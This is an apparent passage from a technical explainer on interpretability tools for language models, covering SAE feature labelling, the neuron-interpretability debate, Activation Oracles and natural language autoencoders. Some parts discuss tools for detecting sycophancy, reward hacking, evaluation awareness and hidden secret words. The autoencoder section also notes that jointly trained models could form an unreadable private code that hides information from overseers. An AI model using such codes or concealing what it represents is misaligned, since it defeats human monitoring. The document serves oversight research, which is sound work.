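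On 100 Gemma features, first drafts based on passages from Neuronpedia scored 82.1. Liu and colleagues also tried short-context probing, which needs no collection of texts. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a very short template and records which ones activate the feature. First drafts based on this method scored 72.7. Revision raised the scores to 91.4 and 88.5, closing most of the gap. Short templates are poorly suited to features that respond to the meaning of a whole message, though the agent can add context when a feature appears to be of this kind.

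Producing labels this good takes a lot of computation. The agent used about 0.76 million tokens of language-model text per feature, so labelling a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 12 billion. It scored lower on features from a small Qwen model, getting 75.3, or 80.5 when it could reuse strategies it had saved from its work on Gemma.

A label based on activating text can be accurate and still leave out what the feature does. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had well-supported descriptions of both the text that activates the feature and the words that become more likely when it is strengthened. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of the features. One feature responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection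 between them.

People often start with a concept and need to find the feature that represents it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and asked them to find the best feature for each among 131,072. For each concept, the agents wrote test passages, saw which features responded and submitted one. Tan and colleagues then compared it with a reference feature chosen by experts.

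The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, and the experts' features scored 85.6. Agents came closest to the experts on distinguishing the concept from similar text, where the best agent scored 92.9 and the experts' features scored 98.9 (AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.99). The gap was much wider on whether strengthening the feature brought the concept into the model's output, where the scores were 31.5 and 57.8. Some of the experts' features came from public collections already used for changing model outputs, which may have given them an advantage on this measure. The agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the results, and they had trouble separating a concept from the format it usually appears in.

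### Splitting, absorption and coverage gaps

A wide dictionary may divide a single concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. This is harmless if each part is a concept in its own right, as when "mathematics" splits into algebra and calculus. Kim and colleagues are more concerned about what they call incoherent splitting, where two features divide a concept with no discernible boundary. Each feature looks clean alone, so scoring them one at a time won't reveal the problem. DECODE therefore picks out pairs with similar directions for inspection. In one such pair from the Gemma dictionary, both features activate on tokens beginning with "sta".

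Absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to follow a concept, but on some examples a more specific feature activates instead. The toy dictionary shows why training can encourage this. When only one feature is allowed, "tired nurse" replaces "nurse" on the ward message. The "nurse" feature would still activate for well-rested nurses, and its top passages would all concern nurses, so its label would look accurate even though anyone using the feature to count nurses would miss the tired ones.

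A dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. Training favours features that remove the most reconstruction error, so a concept that appears once in ten million tokens is unlikely to get one, however important it may be in an audit. Even when the feature exists, there may be few examples to base a label on. The Neuronpedia page for "clamping" draws on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens. A feature that activates once per million tokens would have around two examples there.

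It is difficult to measure how much a dictionary leaves out, because the missing concepts have no features to count. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who helped to found this line of research, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams' dictionaries for the same model did not match. This is unsurprising, since changing one setting in the toy case was enough to change the features that described h.

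### The dispute over whether dictionaries are needed

Researchers turned to SAEs because reading a model's neurons one at a time had failed. These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network in each layer of the model. Many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater who wasn't told which were which found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

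On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that training sparse dictionaries had been largely unnecessary. Researchers usually attributed polysemanticity to superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. Cammarata contends that most apparent mixtures are a single concept that grew related branches during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

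Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model. Researchers, including Cammarata himself, had long cited it as polysemantic because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. He says almost no neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable in the original design, but 99 to 100 percent are after changes to the architecture that kept the training data and model size the same.

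For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of these poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

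Those two figures come from different models and different criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions on his blog thezvi, calls the work solid but points out that it doesn't show a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 percent. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 percent figure, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

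Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he finds several of the examples still polysemantic and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how he counts weak activations and what he regards as a single thing. His "Titanic" neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The "God" feature has a similar problem, and a fair comparison would hold neurons and SAE features to the same test. One can use the V-shape label to make predictions about new images, which counts in its favour. Nobody has yet published such a test for the language-model audit, whose technical paper is still to come.

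Nanda also doubts that understanding each neuron separately would fully explain the model. A neuron with a harmless meaning could combine with others to contribute to something harmful, so an auditor who had labelled every neuron might still miss the harm.

Other researchers have tested related claims with more formal methods. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations of model behaviour built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Many transcoder features closely matched single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation alone predicted when the feature would activate, with a median AUC of at least 0.977,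 so training a dictionary added little.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports the older view. It trained a language model in which only a few of a very large number of neurons can be active at once, so that each one has to specialise. It then trained an ordinary, dense MLP to imitate the specialised one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the specialised neurons. This is direct evidence that superposition can occur in a network trained on natural language. But the dense network had to fit a larger network's concepts into fewer neurons, and a model trained from scratch may be organised differently.

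Goodfire has also measured how far small groups of neurons can account for a model's behavior. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and looked for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the predictions substantially. Most predictions barely changed when the researchers instead removed all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that each rank among the most influential for more than 20 percent of prompts.

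Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, for tasks including addition, closing brackets and copying names from earlier in the text. But on new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer only 10.3 percent of the time, and of twelve or more layers only 3.3 percent. They attribute the unexplained cases partly to the limits of their search and partly to computations that may not be confined to a few neurons. These low figures are compatible with a high share of neurons having one main function, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of them jointly produce a prediction.

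Cammarata's argument, even if correct, concerns MLP neurons, while most of the dictionaries discussed here read the residual stream. Each neuron passes through its own nonlinear step, which somewhat favors aligning concepts with single neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so reading it still requires directions from a probe or a dictionary. Reading neurons instead avoids training an SAE, but the neurons still have to be labelled, and Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 460,000 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

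## Training a decoder to answer questions about activations

Labelling features is slow because someone has to work out what each direction means and describe it in words. Language models already turn activations into words when they generate text, so researchers have tried putting a saved activation into a language model's prompt and asking the model about it.

### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

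Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, get a model to answer questions about activations without any extra training. Both run the model on a new prompt and insert an activation saved from an earlier run, either as one of the prompt's token vectors or at a later layer. The model then continues as usual. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) still uses both methods as baselines. Their weakness is that the model hasn't been trained to interpret the inserted vector. When Karvonen and colleagues used this approach to ask yes/no questions of models without such training, the answers were close to chance. They suspect this was because the models were sensitive to the prompt's format, rather than because they were incapable of the task.

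In LatentQA, published later in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained the decoder to answer questions about activations. Their training questions were about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Other researchers trained similar decoders to interpret SAE features or to describe what a model has inferred about its user, but mostly tested them on the kinds of question used in training. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced Activation Oracles, which use LatentQA's basic method with more varied training data so that the decoder might answer questions unlike any in its training.

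### From a saved activation to an answer

An Activation Oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. Training adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what the layers compute while leaving the original weights unchanged. A single copy can produce the training activations with the adapter switched off, then learn to read them with it switched on. Each oracle works for one target model and its fine-tuned versions.

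For three tokens of the ward message, saved at layer 18, the oracle's prompt would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the user's job?" The first three question marks are the placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one saved activation at each of them, using the formula

p′ = p + ‖p‖ · h/‖h‖

where p is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, h is the saved activation and ‖·‖ is length. The ward message has h = (2, 1.5, 0), whose length is 2.5, so h/‖h‖ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). If p is (0, 3, 4), with a length of 5, the software adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, 3, 0), and the result is (4, 6, 4). The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

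This scaling, called norm-matching, brings activations from any layer or source to the same scale. The oracle therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length, and an activation of (4, 3, 0) would have produced the same result. The direction shows that "nurse" is stronger than "tired", but not whether both are strong or both are faint. Karvonen and colleagues also give oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, to find out what fine-tuning changed. Norm-matching gives a tiny difference the same length as a large one.

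LatentQA replaced the activation at the placeholder instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, training inflated the oracle's own activations at the placeholders 20-fold if the replacement came after the first layer and 100,000-fold if it came after the second. Adding a norm-matched vector solved the problem. They chose to inject after the second layer because injecting after the first lowered Llama-3.3-70B's test results by 1 to 11 percent. In the two smaller open models, the choice made no significant difference to training.

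An oracle can interpret a vector taken from layer 18 even though it is injected after layer 2. Giving the layer number in the prompt helps. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also hypothesizes that activations are much alike from one layer to the next except at the very start of the network, so the injected vector is already in roughly the right format.

### Three kinds of training data

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
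|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | A language model that can see the system prompt |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | "Does this text mention London?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby tokens | 600,000 | "Can you predict the previous 3 tokens that came before this?" | The text itself |

The system-prompt examples come from the LatentQA dataset. In a typical example, the system prompt tells the target model to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe the model's manner of speaking from its activations. Half of the examples give the oracle activations from a whole segment of the conversation, such as the user's message, and the other half give it activations from one to three tokens.

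For classification, Karvonen and colleagues rewrote labelled datasets as questions about sentiment, verb tense, factual truth and similar properties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote around 20 versions of each question so that the oracle would not depend on one wording. Two-thirds of the examples use a single activation, whose position varies among the last few tokens because a fixed position made the oracle brittle. The researchers favoured single activations because an oracle given the whole text's activations can often answer by reconstructing the text.

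Predicting nearby tokens needs no labels, because any passage of text already contains the right answer. If the decoder receives the activation at "charting" in the ward message and has to predict the previous three words, the answer is "still behind on". It can also be trained to predict the words that follow. The researchers could therefore produce as many examples as they wanted, and they drew them equally from web pages and conversations with chatbots. Anthropic compares this task to the pre-training of language models, which also involves predicting text. Most of an oracle's training therefore rewards recovering words, not reporting what the target model has concluded from them.

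The full set has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training on it took about 10 hours for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Llama-3.3-70B took about 90 chip-hours on the H200, which has more memory. Adding each kind of data generally improved results on questions the oracles had not been trained for.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried training oracles on questions about SAE features. They labelled the first 20,000 features in each of three SAE dictionaries for Qwen3-8B and kept about 45,000 labels that scored above 80 percent on detection. The labels cost roughly $1,000 and the results were mixed, so they left this data out of the final recipe.

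### Three questions about the same message

Suppose a researcher saves the activations for the ward message once and asks an oracle three questions about them. The answers are invented, but each shows a tendency that researchers have found in real oracles.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| "What is the user's job?" | "The user is a nurse." |
| "Is the user a nurse?" | "No." |
| "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" | "Someone is asking for help after a busy day." |

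The opening question presupposes that the activations contain information about a job, and the oracle will probably name one even if they don't. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

The "No" contradicts the answer above it, although both answers are about the same activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the activation contains. Someone who asked only this question would wrongly conclude that the target model had missed the clues.

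The last answer is true, but it would also be true of many other messages. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that 49.4 percent of the answers about a varied set of reasoning problems were vague or generic. The researchers got vague answers from every type of question they tried. For example, when they asked whether the target model was missing any information, one oracle answered that the assistant was "not sure if it is missing any information."

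Asking several questions does not reliably expose a false answer. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, then asked the model's oracle three questions about the same few tokens of the model's reasoning. All three answers were wrong, but two of them agreed in mentioning fish. The oracle mentioned the number of fish caught on the first day when asked what information the model was missing, the number of fish in a pond when asked what the model was uncertain about, and eggs laid by hens when asked about alternatives.

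A wrong answer also doesn't show that the activation lacks the information. An activation may represent "nurse" even though the oracle fails to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the term "AO-verbalizability" for an oracle's ability to turn what an activation represents into the intended answer.

### Choosing tokens, layer and wording

By default, the oracle receives the activations of every token in the prompt. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, this worked better than using a single token's activations on every task except Taboo, in which the target model gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions named the word 4.4 percent of the time from the full prompt, but 21.6 percent of the time from just the token that opens the assistant's turn. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend the full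 sequence for most cases, because an auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't check which setting works better.

An oracle can look worse than it is when it reads activations from too few tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tests whether oracles can explain why Qwen3-8B is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it had only the last activation, and 2.10 when it had the last 50. With about 20, it did as well as Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the text, and with 50 it did better. False details also became less common with more activations. But a longer span gives the oracle more text to reconstruct, which makes it harder to show that a correct answer reflects anything beyond that text.

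The choice of layer matters less, though it still affects some results. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the target model. All three depths worked about equally well on ordinary classification, as did 33 and 66 percent, which were not used in training. Activations from the first tenth of the network gave much worse results. For finding secrets, 50 percent worked better than 75. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, performance on Qwen3-8B peaked at layer 22, about 62 percent of the way through.

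Wording can change results substantially, particularly for yes/no questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can shift accuracy by 20 percentage points. The paper recommends ignoring the written answer and comparing the logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token. Suppose "Yes" gets 4.1 and "No" gets 4.6 for the nurse's ward message, while the scores for a teacher's message are 1.0 and 5.2. The oracle answers "No" both times, but the margin between the scores is 0.5 for the nurse and 4.2 for the teacher, which ranks the two correctly. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle's written answers were 50 percent accurate, which is chance, while the margin gave an AUC of 0.83.

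*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues reported on sycophancy largely to this habit of answering "No". But Jakkli and colleagues reported AUCs of roughly 0.55 to 0.60, and a bias towards "No" does not lower an AUC calculated from logits. Unless they calculated theirs from the written answers, something else must account for much of the gap.

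The oracle's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. When Jakkli and colleagues asked open questions about why Qwen3-32B was about to change course, only about 10 percent of the answers were both correct and specific. With four possible reasons to choose from, the oracle was right 66 percent of the time, but that test had only 15 questions. A language model given just the same few tokens scored 47 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the options themselves evidently gave away part of the answer.

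Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-finding task and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. A user without known answers can't do that, but can average over several versions of a question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used this approach to find out whether a model took its situation for a test or for real use. The researchers offered the words "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last, and averaged the logit differences. They also asked the question with and without an instruction to answer in one of the two words, and at three layer depths, making twelve combinations.

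### Later recipes and AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* introduced AObench, a set of eleven tests for oracles. Some test whether the oracle can report a fact about the target model's computation, such as the numbers in a sum or the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others check whether the oracle gets the subject of the text wrong, makes up details or gives answers too general to be wrong. Another checks whether the oracle's answers change when it is given activations from the same tokens in different contexts. AObench adjusts the scores so that guessing gets 0.

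The researchers started from the original recipe for Qwen3-8B and changed one thing at a time:

| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Nearby-token task on the target model's own reasoning | 0.274 |
| New question-and-answer dataset | 0.310 |
| Both, plus five layers at once and stronger injection | 0.435 |

The new question-and-answer dataset replaced LatentQA. The researchers thought LatentQA taught the oracle to guess, because its questions often couldn't be answered from the activations. For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split pieces of the target model's written reasoning in two, then wrote a question about each second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. For the ward message, the first part might end with "They only have ten minutes, so", and the question might be which dish the model will suggest. The oracle receives only activations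 from the first part. The second part supplies the correct answer, which the oracle can learn to give if the target model had already settled on an omelette by the end of the first.

The final recipe also doubles the strength of the injection, so that p′ = p + 2‖p‖ · h/‖h‖. This raised the overall score only slightly, but it raised the score for avoiding false details from 79 to 85 percent. The evidence for using several layers is mixed. In the full paper, using five neighbouring layers added about 0.05 to the AObench score. The abstract of the workshop version, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reports negative results for multi-layer oracles, which had lower training loss but no substantial gain on later tests.

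The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement but still a low score. The researchers also caution that the language models that judge open answers are inconsistent and that several tests are sensitive to wording. They used AObench to choose the layers and the injection strength, so the 0.435 score may partly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

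In August 2026, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published *Scaling activation oracles to trillion-parameter models*. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested their oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, which had learned to predict that model's behaviour and reconstruct its input text. The oracle's AUC averaged 0.796 over five tests for behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it). These tests are not part of AObench, so the two recipes have still not been compared directly.

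### A simple interface in return for mechanism

Karvonen and colleagues say that the method gives users an interface almost as simple as a chatbot's, but that users lose the ability to trace an answer to its cause. Researchers can also combine SAE features into an account of how a model works, but an oracle's answers don't combine in this way.

Oracles are convenient to use. In one task, finding what fine-tuning had changed in a model, an earlier method tunes the strength of its interventions over about 100 trial runs, while Karvonen and colleagues used a single question with their oracle and never revised it. Anthropic hopes that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", since a researcher looking for a new property only has to describe it.

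Anthropic lists other drawbacks. An oracle's answers cover only what someone asks about, whereas an SAE could in principle reveal something nobody thought to look for. An oracle may also be capable enough to make inferences that the target model hasn't made. Suppose the target model's activations represent several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle trained to predict demographics might infer the conclusion from the clues and wrongly report that the target model represents the user as Irish. A linear probe is less likely to make this error because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

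Asking the target model directly sometimes works as well as asking the oracle. In an informal test, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among its fourteen details. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions worked about as well. This is only one example, but the researchers saw no clear advantage in using the oracle and didn't pursue the task.

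Answering a question with an oracle also takes more compute than producing the activation did, because each answer is several tokens long and each token needs a pass through the whole oracle. If a question will come up many times and labelled examples are available, a probe is usually the better choice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained on narrow tasks of this kind consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

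## Training a decoder to describe activations without labels

Activation Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, but nobody knows everything an activation represents. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, avoid this problem by checking each description against the activation itself. One language model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

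### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer starts as a full copy of the target model. Its fixed prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector and contains one special token to mark where the vector goes. The saved activation replaces that token's embedding, the vector that a token has before the first layer. An oracle instead receives the activation after its second layer.

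Before inserting an activation, the software rescales it to length 1 and multiplies it by a constant, so its original length is lost, as with an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting the constant near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is far above the length of a typical embedding. They suspect that a vector this long passes almost unchanged through the early layers to layers that can interpret it.

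The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but it keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt. The reconstruction is a learned linear map of the reconstructor's activation at the last token, plus a constant vector.

### Regression for one model, reinforcement learning for the other

Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

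L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation rescaled to length 1, z is a description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The ward message had the activation (2, 1.5, 0), which becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) after rescaling. Suppose the verbalizer writes three descriptions of it:

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
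| "A tired nurse wants a quick recipe." | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.02 | +0.39 |
| "A nurse is talking about work." | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | +0.01 |
| "Someone is very tired." | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.39 |

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the activation as target. Its output vector changes smoothly with its weights, so one can calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

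This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is words. A small change to its weights can't make the word "nurse" slightly better, only more or less likely to be chosen. The verbalizer therefore needs reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward is the negative of the squared error. For their NLAs on open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of descriptions for each activation and compares each description's reward with the group's average. In the example, the verbalizer would become more likely to mention both the job and the tiredness. Each training step updates both models, and each update is computed as if the other model were fixed.

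### What keeps the text readable

The loss compares the reconstructed activation with the original, so a false or unreadable description would score just as well as a true one if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it. The verbalizer and reconstructor, trained together, could develop a code that people can't read. The verbalizer could also copy the input text, which would put the reconstructor in nearly the same state as the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by limiting descriptions to under 500 tokens and training on longer passages, but their descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences.

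Training could produce a private code instead of readable descriptions. When it started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding, and it wrote nonsense. In some of these early runs, the text degenerated further while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

Training begins with a supervised stage that uses summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus receives a passage cut off at a random point and lists the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This stage typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation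 holds, and they may bias what the verbalizer writes later.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from this style. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes it, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token and those it had just after the warm start:

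KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's current probability, q is its probability after the warm start, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, an English word and a garbled string, and the warm start gave the string a probability of 0.001. If reinforcement learning raises that to 0.01, the KL divergence is about 0.01. If it raises it to 0.9, the divergence is about 5.9, and the string would have to improve the reconstruction a great deal to outweigh the penalty.

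The measures appear to keep the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. It would have fallen much further if the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on exact wording. However, the writing got steadily worse over training.

Neither the reconstruction loss nor the KL penalty ensures that the descriptions are true. "A tired teacher" is as fluent as "a tired nurse", so the KL penalty hardly distinguishes the right phrase from the wrong one, and the loss does so only if the error moves the reconstruction away from the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and a description can do that without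 being accurate.

### What a higher FVE means

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 finished training with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. A released NLA for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, reached 0.752 on its own training data, which was half chatbot conversations and half web text. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

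Within a training run, descriptions generally became more informative as FVE rose, but FVE is less useful for comparing models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information.

Even within a run, more training can make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for solving a maths problem and less informative about when a book was written. They suggest that the verbalizer may replace details that help an auditor with ones that help the reconstructor. The decision to stop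 training should therefore be based on tests that resemble the NLA's intended use, not on FVE alone.

### Chalnev's version

Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method and described it in a forum post, *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, which compares the method to translating a sentence into another language and back. Chalnev trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B instead of full copies of the model. The decoder follows the design of an Activation Oracle and was first trained on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and nearby-token prediction. It was then trained with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions per activation and a KL penalty against the original Qwen3-8B. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, which reached about 0.8.

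The descriptions often had the right structure but the wrong details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. At most tokens, the descriptions covered only the text just before them, but at full stops they often summarised the whole sentence.

Chalnev also tested whether a description could be used to identify its original activation in a pool of 1,000. The activation rebuilt from the description was closest to the original 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the result as the earliest evidence that the training objective can produce text that identifies activations without describing them.

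A decoder's description can omit information that the activations contain. Chalnev tested a decoder on activations from just before the answer to sums with two-digit results. It never gave the right answer in 50 attempts, and mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10 or 12 regardless of the sum. A linear probe on the same activations identified the answer's first digit every time.

### Reading for themes and repetition

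Single details in the descriptions are often false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for their themes. They give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs at several tokens. The table shows invented descriptions for four tokens of the ward message.

| Token | Description |
|---|---|
| "charting" | Hospital worker complains about paperwork, perhaps a nurse in intensive care. |
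| The full stop after it | Exhausted nurse at the end of a shift; a request for help likely follows. |
| "cook" | Tired medical worker wants a quick meal; mentions two children at home. |
| "minutes" | Nurse asks for a fast dinner; a short recipe likely follows. |

All four descriptions involve medical work, and three mention a nurse. A researcher could reasonably take "the target model represents the user as a nurse" as a hypothesis. Only one description mentions intensive care, which could be the verbalizer's own inference from the patients' lines. Children also appear in only one description, and the message doesn't mention any, so that claim about the text is false.

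In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. But the descriptions of neighbouring tokens aren't independent evidence. Their activations come from nearly the same text, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

The researchers used this approach to investigate the stray Russian reply from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and four similar cases, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply, long before the reply began, and almost never named other foreign languages. The verbalizer was therefore not just naming foreign languages at random.

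In the Russian case, the mention of vodka in the user's message does not seem to have caused the reply. Descriptions of earlier tokens already referred to Russian, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

The descriptions suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's native language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the NLA. Proving that these examples caused the behaviour would require retraining the model without them.

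### Descriptions compared with answers

An NLA needs no labelled answers, so researchers can train it on activations from any text, including activations whose content nobody knows how to label. Users also don't need to have a question in mind, as the Russian case showed.

The drawback is that people using the decoder can't choose what a description covers. To find out whether the target model represents its user as having children, they can only decode activations from more tokens, or sample more descriptions of the same activation, and hope the subject comes up. The descriptions are ordinary text, so software can search them.

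The choice of layer also limits the description. A standard NLA reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model. Bazzani and Mossing found that for some models trained to hide a secret word, their NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. They built a version that reads activations from 28 layers but reconstructs only one. It was better than the single-layer version at finding words that were readable mainly in early layers, and did about as well or better on their other tests.

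A verbalizer can also learn to answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their Opus 4.6 verbalizer on LatentQA's questions, and it answered new questions better than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning. But a copy that had first learned to predict the preceding words often did as well and took less computation. They concluded that training an NLA is not currently the most practical way to get a good question-answering decoder.

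### The cost of a description

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute because two language models have to learn together. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, about 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took about 90 chip-hours, on a newer chip. A developer may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse theirs on lightly fine-tuned copies.

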